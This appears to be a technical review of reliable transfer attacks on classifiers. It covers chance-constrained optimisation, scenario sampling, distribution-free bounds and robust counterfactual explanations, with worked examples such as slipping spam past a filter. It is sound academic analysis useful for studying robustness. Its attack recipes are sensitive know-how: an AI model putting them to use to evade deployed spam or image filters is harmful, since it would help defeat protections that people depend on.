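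An attacker can therefore reach α = 0.995 for this input, although 0.995 is above the limit. The roots are about 1.86 and 49, and both satisfy the original equation, before squaring. The success probability rises past 0.995 at 1.86 and falls back below it at 49. This input is a counterexample to Gubri's claim that, once λ = 0 has been ruled out, only one intensity gives a success probability of exactly α. He says to keep the root that satisfies the original equation, but here both do, so the attacker also has to choose the one closest to zero, which is 1.86.

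The highest success probability available past the boundary is Φ(s/√c) if b + c is zero or positive, although no finite intensity attains it. If b + c is negative, the maximum is

Φ( s / √(c − (b + c)²/v(1)) ),

and the attacker attains it at the turning point. Computing this value first shows whether the required α is possible along the line. For an input on the wrong side of the boundary, the attacker needs the corresponding check for λ below 1.

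### How ridge regularisation changes the limit

Ridge regularisation can raise the limit considerably. Suppose the victim in the example uses a ridge penalty with 2κ = 1 on the slopes and none on the intercept. The matrix H is the inverse of the original Σ, so its entries for the two slopes are 1 and 100. When H is diagonal, the ridge formulas multiply both the mean and the standard deviation of a slope by h/(h + 2κ), where h is the slope's entry in H. The slope of x₁ falls from 2 to 1 and its standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. The slope of x₂ falls only from 1 to 0.99.

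Each slope has the same relative uncertainty as before. But the perpendicular direction has turned from (2, 1) to almost (1, 1), so the attack relies less on the poorly known slope. The limit for (1, 1) rises from 0.994 to 0.99995.

The distance to the surrogate's boundary grows from 1.79 to 2.12 because the slopes are smaller, but the perturbation norm needed to fool the victim with probability 0.99 falls from 10.94 to 3.31. Regularisation has therefore made the classifier much easier to attack for an attacker who needs high reliability, though an evaluator who looked only at the distance to the boundary would conclude the opposite. These figures depend on the linear approximation behind the ridge formulas, which is rough for a slope that the penalty cuts in half. They still agree in direction with Gubri's finding that a very strong penalty can help the attacker.

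### Computing cost

Solving the quadratic takes almost no time, but computing Σ can take a lot of time and memory. It requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which Gubri names as the main computational limit. In an experiment with photographs of cats and dogs, he therefore reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which still left 12,288 features. The matrix then has about 151 million entries and takes up 1.2 gigabytes in double precision. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, it would take up about 180 gigabytes. The time for a direct inversion grows roughly with the cube of the number of features.

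Van de Wiel and colleagues show how to replace the large matrix inversion in ridge regression with the inversion of an n × n matrix, where n is the number of training examples. This saves computation when there are fewer examples than features, as in their field of genomics, where a study may measure thousands of variables on a small number of patients. It would save little for a spam filter trained on far more emails than it has features.

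The attacker can also avoid computing the whole inverse, since the quadratic depends on Σ only through a, b and c. The perpendicular step is always a multiple of w, so the attacker can multiply Σ by the slope vector (with a 0 in front for the intercept) once and use the result to find b and c for every input. Only a requires a new calculation for each input. The attacker can find these products by solving systems of linear equations, which takes less work than a full inversion and allows approximate solvers when the matrix is very large.

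### What the method assumes

Gubri assumes that the attacker knows how the victim fits its model and that both have very large training samples.

The calculation also assumes that the two samples are about the same size. The attacker computes Σ from the surrogate's data, but the spread of the victim's parameters depends on how much data the victim has. For unregularised models, an attacker who knows the victim's sample size can correct Σ by multiplying it by the surrogate's sample size and dividing by the victim's. If the victim in the example had four times as much data as the surrogate, an intensity of 1.19 would be enough for α = 0.95, instead of 1.735. If it had only a quarter as much, the limit along the line would be 0.89, and no intensity would reach 0.95.

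Standard errors can be too low even in a large sample if the number of features is also large. Sur and Candès simulated logistic regressions with 4,000 training examples and 800 features. For features with no true effect, the classical formula gave a standard deviation of 2.66 for the estimated slopes, but the actual value was about 4.75. The statistical program R computes standard errors from the fitted probabilities, as Gubri's estimate of Σ does. These were also too low, and for a typical slope they stayed below 4.5 in all 10,000 repetitions.

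If an attacker's standard deviations were all 2.66/4.75, or about 0.56, times their correct values and everything else was right, a perturbation designed to succeed with probability 0.95 would succeed with probability only about 0.82.

In another of these simulations, the estimated slopes were also about 1.5 times too large on average. This matters less to the attacker, because the slopes of a surrogate and a victim fitted to samples of the same size are similarly inflated. Sur and Candès cite an earlier result that supports the classical approximation when the number of examples is much larger than the square of the number of features. With 800 features, that would mean far more than 640,000 examples.

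*The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) gives corrected formulas for the bias and variance that are accurate when the number of features is a substantial fraction of the number of examples. An attacker could replace H⁻¹ with the corrected variance and keep the rest of the method the same. The formulas apply to unregularised models, so they do not cover Gubri's experiment with photographs, which used ridge regularisation and had about one feature for every two images.

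## Finding the smallest perturbation over all directions

Gubri calls his search along a single line "suboptimal" and leaves the search over all directions to future work. Standard results from chance-constrained optimisation are enough to do that search exactly, under the same normal approximation for the victim's parameters. In the two-feature example, the smallest perturbation for α = 0.95 has norm 2.40, compared with 3.10 for the scaled step.

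### The constraint as a cone

Let x = x0 + δ be the altered input and x̃ the same input with a 1 in front. The victim's score at x has mean m(x) = β̂ᵀx̃ and standard deviation sd(x) = √(x̃ᵀΣx̃). For an input with true label 1, the victim errs with probability at least α exactly when

m(x) + z·sd(x) ≤ 0.

The expected score must therefore be at least z standard deviations below zero. For label 0, only the sign of m(x) changes.

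The Stanford University lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* derive this form for any linear inequality with normally distributed coefficients and classify it as a second-order cone constraint if the required probability is at least one half. The name comes from the condition ‖u‖ ≤ t, whose solutions form a cone. Here sd(x) is the length of the vector Σ^(1/2)x̃, where Σ^(1/2) is a matrix square root of Σ, so the constraint limits that length by an amount that depends linearly on x.

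Such a constraint makes the problem convex because, if two inputs satisfy it, so does every input on the segment between them. At the midpoint of two inputs, m equals the average of its values at those inputs, and sd is at most the average of its values there, by the triangle inequality. The attacker is therefore looking for the point of a convex set closest to x0. If the set is not empty, there is exactly one such point, and any local minimum is that point. The solver has no false roots to discard, and it returns a perturbation of zero if x0 already meets the constraint.

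Convexity also means the intensities that work along any line form a single interval. For the input (2, −3) in the earlier example, with α = 0.995, that interval ran from about 1.86 to 49.

When α is below one half, z is negative and the argument no longer holds. Uncertainty now helps the attacker, and the inputs that fail the constraint, rather than those that satisfy it, form a convex set. For example, suppose α = 0.1 and the surrogate is the same as before, with β̂ = (1, 2, 1) and variances of 0.04, 1 and 0.01. The inputs (−2, 5.5) and (2, −2.5) both have an expected score of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so they fool the victim with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.11. Halfway between them, at (0, 1.5), the expected score is still 2.5 but the standard deviation is only 0.25, so almost every possible victim classifies the input correctly. An evaluator looking for the smallest change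 with at least a 10% chance of success may therefore find several locally best perturbations and have to compare them.

### Why the best direction differs from the perpendicular one

The table compares the scaled step with the smallest perturbation in any direction, for x0 = (1, 1) with true label 1.

| Required success probability (α) | Norm of the scaled step | Smallest perturbation | Its norm |
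|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.79 | (−1.60, −0.80) | 1.79 |
| 0.9 | 2.51 | (−1.47, −1.72) | 2.26 |
| 0.95 | 3.10 | (−1.33, −2.00) | 2.40 |
| 0.975 | 4.26 | (−1.26, −2.16) | 2.50 |
| 0.99 | 10.94 | (−1.21, −2.32) | 2.62 |
| 0.995 | None | (−1.19, −2.42) | 2.70 |
| 0.999 | None | (−1.16, −2.62) | 2.86 |

The scaled step lowers the score mainly through x₁, whose slope the attacker knows poorly. The best perturbation instead brings x₁ close to zero, where its slope hardly matters, and gets most of the remaining reduction in score by changing x₂, whose slope is precisely estimated. Raising α from 0.95 to 0.99 then increases the norm by only 9%, whereas the norm of the scaled step more than triples. If the attacker is limited to a norm of 3.10, the scaled step fails on 5% of possible victims, but a perturbation of that size in the best direction fails on fewer than one in 10,000.

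The optimality conditions confirm the solution. At the smallest perturbation, δ must point directly against the gradient of the constraint:

δ = −μ( w + z·q(x)/sd(x) ), with μ ≥ 0,

where q(x) is the vector Σx̃ without its first entry. For α = 0.95, the altered input is about (−0.33, −1.00). Its expected score is −0.655 and the standard deviation is 0.398, which is the required ratio of 1.645. The gradient there is (0.639, 0.959), and multiplying it by −2.08 gives (−1.33, −2.00), as required. In a convex problem, a point that passes this test is the best one overall.

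In this formula, the term q(x)/sd(x) turns the step away from features with uncertain slopes. If only the intercept is uncertain, as in the made-up spam filter, q(x) is zero and scaling the perpendicular step gives the smallest perturbation. The best direction is also perpendicular if q(x) is parallel to w at the solution, but this is unlikely when some slopes are much better estimated than others.

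Solving this problem takes more computation than solving a quadratic for each input. General-purpose cone solvers are widely available, and their running time typically grows with the cube of the number of features. Inverting the matrix that gives Σ scales the same way, so the limits on image size described earlier apply here too.

### Limits on the input

Gubri also leaves constraints on the altered input to future work, but many are easy to add to the convex problem. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker adds two linear inequalities for each pixel. The constraint is δᵢ = 0 for each feature that the attacker cannot change, and δᵢ ≥ 0 if content may be added but not removed.

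These limits can make the smallest perturbation larger or leave no solution at all. If x₂ cannot fall below −0.5 in the example, the smallest perturbation for α = 0.95 becomes (−2.47, −1.50), with norm 2.89, because the attacker has to rely on the uncertain slope. If neither feature can fall below −0.5, no permitted input reaches a success probability of 0.95. The highest is about 0.82, at the corner (−0.5, −0.5). Clipping the unrestricted solution to the permitted range does worse, giving (−0.33, −0.5) and a success probability of about 0.66.

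The problem is harder when features must be whole numbers, such as the word counts in an email, because the fractional values between two permitted counts are not permitted. *Robust solutions for stochastic and distributionally robust chance-constrained binary knapsack problems* (2021) deals with the same kind of cone constraint when each variable can only be 0 or 1, as when a filter records only whether each word is present. Dropping the whole-number requirement leaves a convex problem, whose solution still gives a lower limit on the size of the perturbation.

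### Fooling every victim in an ellipsoid

The cone constraint has another reading that involves no probability. Consider all the victims whose parameters β lie within a chosen statistical distance ρ of the surrogate's:

(β − β̂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(β − β̂) ≤ ρ².

These parameters fill an ellipsoid that is long in the directions where the attacker is uncertain and short elsewhere. The highest score that any victim in the ellipsoid gives x is m(x) + ρ·sd(x), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. An input therefore fools all of these victims if and only if it satisfies the cone constraint with ρ in place of z.

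This is the approach of robust optimisation, in which a constraint must hold for every value in a set. *Selected topics in robust convex optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2007) reviews its links with chance constraints. *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes for large robust nonlinear SVM classifiers* (Couellan and Jan, 2017) uses the same equivalence to train a classifier. In that problem, the inputs vary within an ellipsoid and the designer chooses the parameters.

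The smallest perturbation is the perpendicular step from x0 to the boundary of one victim in the ellipsoid, the one that is hardest to fool at the altered input. In the example with α = 0.95, this victim has parameters (1.17, 0.64, 0.96). It gives x0 a score of 2.76, and its slopes have norm 1.15, so its boundary is 2.40 units from x0. If the attacker had known in advance which victim this was, the ordinary formula for a known classifier would have given the same perturbation.

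An ellipsoid that contains 95% of the possible victims is larger than a 95% chance of success requires. For three parameters under normality, its radius ρ is about 2.80, and a perturbation designed to fool every victim inside it succeeds with probability Φ(2.80), or about 0.997. In the example, this raises the norm from 2.40 to 2.77. The ellipsoid of radius 1.645 contains only 56% of the possible victims, but the perturbation designed for it also fools most of those outside, since a victim can have unusual parameters and still give the altered input a negative score.

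The excess grows with the number of parameters. With 100 parameters, the 95% ellipsoid has a radius of about 11.2, while the chance constraint still requires only 1.645. An attacker who used the ellipsoid might conclude that no perturbation works, even though a fairly small one would work.

### The highest probability any input can reach

Even with a free choice of direction, the success probability has a ceiling. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to −m(x) gives

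−m(x) ≤ √(β̂ᵀΣ⁻¹β̂) · sd(x),

so no input can place the expected score more than √(β̂ᵀΣ⁻¹β̂) standard deviations below zero. In the example, β̂ᵀΣ⁻¹β̂ is 25 + 4 + 100 = 129, and its square root is 11.4.

The attacker may be unable to get that far. Reaching the limit requires x̃ to be a multiple of −Σ⁻¹β̂, which is (−25, −2, −100) here, but x̃ always starts with 1 and only a negative multiple would achieve that. The success probability then rises towards a lower limit as the input moves further and further away. This limit depends only on the slopes:

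√(wᵀΣ_w⁻¹w) = √(4 + 100) ≈ 10.2.

This happens because the ellipsoid, at radius 10.2, reaches a victim with an intercept of 1 and slopes of zero. That victim labels every input 1, so no perturbation can fool it. An attacker who wants the opposite error, where the true label is 0, can attain the full limit of 11.4 at the input (0.08, 4).

Both quantities are Wald statistics, which measure how far a set of estimates lies from zero relative to its sampling error. β̂ᵀΣ⁻¹β̂ is used to test whether all the parameters could be zero, and wᵀΣ_w⁻¹w to test whether all the slopes could be. A reliable attack is therefore possible when there is strong evidence that the surrogate's features matter. With two features, the slopes are jointly significant at the 5% level if wᵀΣ_w⁻¹w exceeds 5.99. Its square root then exceeds about 2.45, and some perturbation has a calculated success probability above 0.99.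 If the slope of x₂ in the example were as uncertain as that of x₁, the statistic would be 5 and the upper limit on the success probability would be about 0.987.

With many features, the ceiling can be high even if none of them has a real effect. For 100 such features, the statistic for their fitted slopes averages about 100, which gives a ceiling of about 10 standard deviations. The attacker would then calculate a success probability of almost 1 for a direction determined entirely by noise.

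An upper limit of 10.2 standard deviations does not make the corresponding probability believable either. According to the Stanford slides, a required probability of 0.999 is meaningless unless one is sure of the distribution's tails. A normal approximation to fitted parameters is least trustworthy in the tails.

### When only the mean and covariance are known

An attacker who distrusts the normal approximation can ask for a perturbation that works for every distribution with the given mean and covariance. The step that makes this possible is Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. A random quantity exceeds its mean by k standard deviations or more with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this bound equal to 1 − α gives

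k = √(α/(1 − α)),

and the attacker uses k in place of z. At α = 0.95, k is √19, or 4.36, compared with 1.645 under normality. The smallest perturbation in the example grows from norm 2.40 to 3.33. If the parameters do turn out to be normal, this perturbation fails on only about one victim in 150,000.

No smaller factor would cover every distribution. Suppose 5% of the possible victims give the altered input a score 4.36 standard deviations above the mean, and the other 95% a score 0.23 standard deviations below. This distribution has the right mean and variance, so the attacker has to allow for it. It could describe a company that has a 5% chance of having trained on very different data, but it is a poor description of ordinary sampling variation. An attacker who assumes that the scores are symmetric around their mean can halve the two-sided Chebyshev bound. This reduces the factor at α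 = 0.95 to √10, or 3.16, and the norm in the example to about 2.89.

*Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) points out that the distribution-free constraint is convex for every required probability between 0 and 1, because k is always positive. At α = 0.5, k equals 1, so the expected score has to be one standard deviation beyond the surrogate's boundary to guarantee a 50% chance of fooling the classifier. Moving the input only as far as the boundary doesn't guarantee this without normality or symmetry.

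The norm needed for the distribution-free guarantee rises quickly with α. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Flexibility Planning for Integrated Energy System* (2021) compares the two factors and finds the distribution-free one two to five times as strict. At α = 0.99, the distribution-free factor is 9.95, just below the example's ceiling of 10.2, and the perturbation needs a norm of about 42 instead of 2.62. With this factor, the attacker can guarantee only probabilities below W/(1 + W), where W is the Wald statistic for the slopes. For W = 104, this limit is 0.9905.

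In *Minimax Probability Machine*, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested a guarantee of this kind on real data. They trained linear classifiers to maximise the accuracy guaranteed for any distribution of inputs with the estimated means and covariances. On a diabetes dataset, the guaranteed accuracy was 31.2% and the test accuracy was 73.8%. On a breast cancer dataset, the figures were 84.4% and 97.2%. The guarantee was below the test accuracy on all five datasets, which suggests that accuracy on real distributions is seldom as low as in the worst case.

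However, the guarantee assumes that the mean and covariance are correct. *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2021) notes that they usually have to be estimated from samples, and *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) adds a correction for errors in both. An attacker who relies on a surrogate also has to estimate the mean and covariance, and replacing z with k does not correct for errors in those estimates.

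Anyone copying the factor from the literature should also check which probability it refers to. For a constraint that must hold with probability 1 − ε, Couellan and Jan print √(ε/(1 − ε)), the reciprocal of the correct factor. At ε = 0.05, their expression gives 0.23 instead of 4.36.

### More than two classes

Gubri's list of future work includes multinomial logistic regression, which has a separate score for each class and assigns the class with the highest one. Write s_y for the score of the true class and s_k for the score of a rival. The victim errs as soon as any rival overtakes the true class, so it is enough to make one chosen rival do so with probability α. The difference s_y − s_k is approximately normal, like the score in the two-class case, so the constraint is the same cone as before,

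mean(s_y − s_k) + z·sd(s_y − s_k) ≤ 0.

The standard deviation has to include the covariance between the parameters of the two classes, since errors that raise both scores together cancel out.

With ten classes, the attacker solves nine convex problems, one for each rival, and keeps the shortest perturbation. This perturbation always meets the constraint but may be longer than necessary, because different victims can make different mistakes. If two rivals independently overtake the true class with probability 0.8 each, the victim errs with probability 0.96, although neither rival alone reaches the required 0.95. Counting both rivals usually adds less than this, because when a victim gives the true class a high score, both rivals are less likely to overtake it. To find the exact minimum, the attacker must use the probability that at least one rival overtakes the true class, and the set of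 inputs that meet the constraint is then generally not convex.

Unlike an untargeted attack, a targeted attack must make the victim predict one particular wrong class, so the target's score has to exceed all nine others at once. This is a joint chance constraint. If the attacker stops at a point where the surrogate's scores for three classes are tied, the target may have the highest score only about a third of the time, instead of the half expected from a two-way tie.

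The Stanford slides include an example with ten random constraints that must all hold with probability 0.9. A solution based on the average coefficients satisfied all ten in 3% of test cases, while two conservative approximations did so in 96%. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) constructs a general class of such approximations. Solutions to these approximations always satisfy the original chance constraint, but may be more conservative than necessary.

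The simplest approximation, Bonferroni's, splits the permitted failure probability equally, as in the ten-email example. For α = 0.95 and nine rival classes, each may outscore the target with probability at most 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. This raises the normal quantile in each constraint from 1.645 to 2.54. All nine constraints are cones, so the inputs that satisfy them all form a convex set, and solving a single convex problem gives the perturbation. *On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (2009) uses this method for control systems and allows unequal shares. An attacker could give most of the 5% to the one or two classes that score close to the target, since the others will rarely outscore it.

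If only the intercepts are uncertain, the attacker can avoid the approximation. The slides show that a joint constraint is already convex when the randomness has a log-concave density, as the normal distribution does, and the constraint function is convex in the decision and the random quantities together. Uncertain intercepts meet the second condition because they are added to the scores, but uncertain slopes do not because they are multiplied by the input.

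The chance-constrained classifier for uncertain data by Peng, Canessa and Allen-Zhao (2021) involves a similar joint constraint, since the correct class has to score higher than every other class. They reject probability inequalities as potentially too conservative and replace the distribution with a finite sample.

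## Solving by sampling possible victims

The cone constraint works because the victim's score is a weighted sum of normally distributed parameters. A decision tree has no such score, and no formula gives the success probability for a neural network. Even with linear classifiers, the constraint does not apply when several conditions must hold together, as when ten emails must all get through. In these cases the attacker can generate N possible victims and count how many the altered input fools or, for the ten emails, how many let all ten through.

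### Where the possible victims come from

Drawing parameters from the fitted normal distribution takes the least computation and can produce thousands of possible victims in seconds. These draws depend on every assumption behind that distribution, including the large-sample approximation, and are possible only for models whose parameter covariance the attacker can compute.

The bootstrap works for any classifier. The attacker resamples its own training data with replacement, up to the original size, and refits the model on each resample. If the attacker uses the same fitting routine as the victim, the refitted models also reflect the effects of that routine, such as early stopping. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so with many features and little data, the refitted models can vary more than real victims would.

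Both methods centre the victims on the surrogate, so they leave out the surrogate's error. If the surrogate and the victim come from separate samples of equal size, the difference between their parameters has covariance 2Σ, not Σ. If the difference is normal, a perturbation designed to succeed with probability 0.95 would succeed with probability Φ(1.645/√2), or about 0.88.

Retraining on fresh samples from the population avoids this problem, but it uses a lot of data. An attacker with 10,000 emails who wants ten separate training sets has 1,000 for each. If the victim trained on 10,000 emails, these ten models vary about three times as much as real victims do. Any difference between the attacker's email and the company's also affects all ten models.

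A Bayesian attacker can draw from a posterior, the distribution of the true parameters given the data and a prior. The posterior accounts for the surrogate's estimation error but not the victim's, because the victim's parameters are also estimates. To get a possible victim, the attacker has to simulate a training set from each posterior draw and fit a model to it. For deep networks, the posterior draws themselves have to be approximated.

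How the possible victims are generated can matter more than how many are drawn. The best measurements come from research on counterfactual explanations, which tell a rejected loan applicant, for example, what changes would have led to approval. This advice should still hold after the lender retrains its model. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) changed neural networks in eight ways on four datasets. Bootstrap retraining altered 4.92% of test predictions on average and new random starting weights altered 4.57%, but small random noise in the parameters altered only 0.95%. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of the explanations from one method designed for parameter noise stayed valid under such noise, but only 11% stayed valid after retraining from new starting weights.

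Making the noise larger did not solve the problem. Setting its size from independently trained networks made it roughly 80 to 90 times as large on that dataset, and in a small trial the method then found no explanation. Two networks can have very different parameters and still make similar predictions, so the distance between their parameters is a poor measure of how much a victim's predictions might differ.

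### Requiring success on a fraction of the draws

Sample average approximation replaces the success probability with the share of draws that the altered input fools, and requires this share to be at least α. For linear victims and an input with true label 1, write sᵢ for the score that victim i assigns. The attacker solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to sᵢ(x0 + δ) ≤ M uᵢ for every i, and u₁ + … + u_N ≤ (1 − α)N,

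where each uᵢ is 0 or 1. If uᵢ is 0, the perturbation has to fool victim i. If uᵢ is 1, the attacker gives up on that victim, and M is a number large enough to make its constraint irrelevant.

The integer variables make the problem hard to solve. With 100 draws and α = 0.95, the attacker may fail to fool five victims, and there are about 75 million ways to choose those five. Solvers can rule out most of these choices without trying them, but the running time can still grow very quickly with N.

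The problem is much easier when the direction of the perturbation is fixed. If a victim, once fooled, stays fooled as the intensity grows, each victim has a critical intensity at which it starts to err. The attacker sorts the 100 critical intensities in increasing order and uses the 95th.

That intensity fools 95% of the draws, but by the binomial distribution it fools fewer than 95% of all possible victims in about 62% of repetitions. Searching over many features makes the shortfall worse, since the attacker has more ways to fit the particular victims drawn. Under suitable conditions the solution approaches the correct one as the number of draws grows, but for a finite N the method alone doesn't guarantee that the perturbation fools 95% of all possible victims.

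The attacker can compensate by requiring a higher share of draws to be fooled. For a single intensity, fooling at least 203 of 208 draws gives 95% confidence that the success probability is at least 0.95. In the two-feature example with x0 = (1, 1), this gives an intensity of about 2.2 on a typical run, compared with the exact value of 1.735.

### Requiring success on every draw

The scenario approach requires the altered input to fool every sampled victim. If the victims are linear, each one adds one linear inequality on the perturbation δ. Minimising ‖δ‖² under these inequalities is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle easily even with thousands of samples. The required probability determines how many victims the attacker must sample but doesn't appear in the program itself.

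A sufficient number is

N ≥ (2/(1 − α)) (ln(1/η) + d),

where d is the number of quantities the attacker chooses and η is the accepted risk that the draws were misleading. With at least this many draws, the solution has a success probability of at least α with confidence 1 − η. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* uses the case d = 1, with the randomness in the input instead of the classifier.

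For α = 0.95 and η = 0.05, tuning only an intensity takes 160 victims. Choosing 57 features freely takes about 2,400.

These numbers are larger than necessary. Campi and Garatti proved a sharper result in 2008, which requires only that a binomial variable with N trials and success probability 1 − α be at most d − 1 with probability no greater than η. The simpler bound follows from this result by a standard tail inequality. Solving the sharper condition directly reduces 160 to 59 and 2,400 to about 1,400.

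The guarantee holds for any distribution of victims, as long as the draws are independent. It also requires that the inputs fooling any one victim form a convex set, and that some input fools all the sampled victims. Linear victims meet the convexity condition because each one misclassifies everything on one side of its boundary. Neural networks generally don't meet it, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an input that fools 2,400 sampled networks.

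Requiring success on every draw can also leave the attacker with no solution. In the two-feature example, about 0.6% of possible victims withstand every intensity along the fixed line. With 160 draws, the chance of including at least one of these victims is about 63%. The attacker would then find no solution, even though an intensity of 1.735 achieves the required success probability of 0.95. With the 59 draws actually needed, the chance is still about 31%.

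### Making gradients usable

Attacks on neural networks usually follow gradients, which show how a small change to each feature would affect the objective. The share of victims fooled is a poor objective for these attacks. It changes only when a victim's prediction flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

One remedy replaces each victim's 0 or 1 with a smooth function of its score, such as its predicted probability of the wrong class. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) averages this probability over 40 bootstrap models and uses the average to train a generative model of the data, which then guides a gradient search. The paper describes the required average, γ, as the minimum fraction of models that should agree. With two classes, however, an average of γ ensures only that a fraction 2γ − 1 of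 the models agree, since a model that disagrees can still contribute almost one half. An average of 0.9 ensures 80% agreement, and an average of 0.975 is needed to ensure 95%.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) gives a stricter condition. It is the average score among the victims that are hardest to fool, and the attacker requires it to be zero or less. With 100 draws and α = 0.95, these are the five victims with the highest scores. If their average is at most zero, the perturbation fools at least 96 of the 100. In general, the constraint is that some number t satisfies

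t + (1/((1 − α)N)) Σ max(sᵢ(x0 + δ) − t, 0) ≤ 0.

This approach needs no integer variables, and the problem is convex when the victims are linear. The gradient comes from the victims that are hardest to fool, so each step adjusts the perturbation to fool those.

CVaR requires a larger perturbation than the original constraint because it depends on how badly the attack fails as well as how often. For normally distributed scores, it replaces the quantile 1.645 with 2.063, which raises the success probability to 0.98. In the two-feature example, the smallest perturbation in any direction grows from 2.40 to about 2.53. The increase can be much larger if a few victims have extreme scores. Some networks produce larger scores than others merely because of how they were trained, so the attacker should put the scores on a common scale before applying CVaR.

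CVaR ensures that the perturbation fools the required share of the sampled victims, but a smooth average ensures this only if the attacker sets the threshold high enough. Neither substitute guarantees success on new victims.

### Testing on fresh victims

For any classifier, the attacker can test a fixed perturbation on newly drawn victims. If the true success probability were below 0.95, the chance of fooling 59 victims out of 59 would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. Fooling all 59 therefore gives 95% confidence that the probability is at least 0.95. If one failure is allowed, the attacker needs 93 victims for the same confidence. With no failures allowed, the same calculation gives the 1,378 draws that Kostrzewa and Zięba use for a success probability of 0.995 with 99.9% confidence.

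To pass reliably, a perturbation needs a true success probability higher than the one it is tested for. At 0.99, it fools all 59 victims only about 55% of the time.

The victims used in the search can't serve for this test, because the attacker chose the perturbation to fool them. With 57 free features, for any 57 linear victims whose slope vectors are linearly independent, there is an input that fools all of them. Fooling them all therefore doesn't show whether the input will fool another victim. The scenario approach can draw a conclusion from the victims used in its search only because its bound accounts for the number of features.

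The test becomes unreliable in the same way if the attacker fails it, adjusts the perturbation and tries again on the same 59 victims. Each new attempt needs new victims, and even then the chance that at least one inadequate perturbation passes by luck grows with each attempt. After ten attempts it could be close to 40%.

Fresh draws also share any error in the distribution they come from. If the attacker bootstraps its own data for both the search and the test, the test will not reveal the surrogate error that the bootstrap leaves out. Only a check against separately trained victims can reveal it.

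### Explanations that must survive retraining

A counterfactual explanation that must remain valid after retraining satisfies almost the same constraint as an α-adversarial example, with the retrained model in place of the victim. But a loan applicant who follows the explanation's advice should actually become a better risk, which changes the true label, whereas a spammer wants the email to remain spam. The lender also knows its current model and training data, which the attacker does not.

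Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, state the requirement as a chance constraint. They study random forests, which classify by a majority vote among decision trees trained with random variation. For inputs from eight datasets, they computed the smallest change that altered the decision of a forest of 100 trees, then tested the changed input on a second forest trained on the same data. Depending on the dataset, between 17% and 92% of the changes also altered the second forest's decision, and on five datasets fewer than half did. The lowest figure came from Spambase, a set of emails described by 57 features.

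Their solution needs no extra training, because the trees in the first forest are already independent draws from the training procedure. If each new tree votes for the desired class with probability p, the number of such votes in a new forest follows a binomial distribution. p must be about 0.59 for a new forest of 100 trees to reach a majority with probability 0.95. The simplest version of the method therefore requires 59% of the existing trees to vote for the desired class, instead of 50%.

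This worked on every dataset except Spambase, whose many continuous features let the search exploit chance patterns in the 100 trees, so the votes overestimated p. Forel and colleagues restored the intended reliability by adding a margin for sampling error, which raises the required share of votes to about 68% at the stricter of their two settings.

They also give a finite-sample guarantee for the case where every tree agrees. With 57 continuous features, it requires about 7,060 trees for a success probability of 0.95 at 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only convex learners, such as trees with a single split, so it does not apply to the forests in their experiments.

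*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) samples inputs instead of new models. The method adds random noise to the altered input 1,000 times and looks for an altered input around which the current network's output is high on average and varies little. On HELOC, a credit dataset, the smallest changes by Euclidean distance stayed valid 13.5% of the time across 50 networks retrained from new starting weights. The method raised this to 98.5%, but increased the average distance from 0.11 to 0.29.

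The experiments are more convincing than the theorem, which assumes that a new network's average output near the altered input stays within a fixed margin of the old network's. Under that assumption, the stated probability approaches 1 as the number of noisy inputs grows, even though no new network has been trained. Most of the uncertainty about the victim is therefore in the assumption. Hamman and colleagues also point out that no guarantee can hold if someone deliberately changes the model to defeat a particular input. A company that has seen the altered email could do this.

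Later work again uses sampled models. In *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024), the user specifies which model changes to expect, such as new data or a new architecture. The paper's method, BetaRCE, trains 32 models with these changes and searches for an input that passes a statistical test on them. For a success probability of 0.9 at 95% confidence, the test amounts to requiring all 32 models to agree.

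On HELOC with bootstrap retraining, the resulting inputs succeeded on only 88.0% of new models. Stępka and colleagues attribute the small shortfall to the 95% confidence level. A more likely cause is that the search tests many candidates on the same 32 models and keeps one that passes. For an input fixed in advance, success on all 32 models would suggest a success probability of about 98%.

*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) takes a Bayesian approach and looks for inputs where the predicted probability is high and its variance is low.

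BetaRCE did better in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, where its inputs succeeded on 97% to 99% of changed models on average, depending on the dataset. But most of those models shared the original training data. Kostrzewa and colleagues ran a test closer to the attacker's situation, with the method again set to 0.9. When the new models were trained on the original data plus more, the success rate was above 0.92 in all six combinations of dataset and classifier. When they were trained only on separate data from the same source, it fell below 0.9 in four of the six. The lowest rates were 0.79 for a neural network on HELOC and 0.80 for logistic regression on a diabetes dataset.

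## Neural networks: sampling weights to improve transfer

The method for logistic regression assumes that each training sample has one best set of parameters, and that these sets scatter around a common centre. But neural networks have many good sets of parameters, often far apart. For example, a network with a single input x might have the score max(w₁x, 0) + max(w₂x, 0) − 1. The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give the score |x| − 1, so they define the same classifier. Their average, (0, 0), gives every input a score of −1, so a normal distribution centred on it would describe the possible victim networks poorly.

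Networks trained separately differ in more than the order of their weights. Research cited in Gubri's dissertation found that they end up in separate regions of the parameter space and disagree on some inputs, even when they are about equally accurate.

Even within one region, the covariance matrix is impractically large. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, it would take up about 5 petabytes in double precision.

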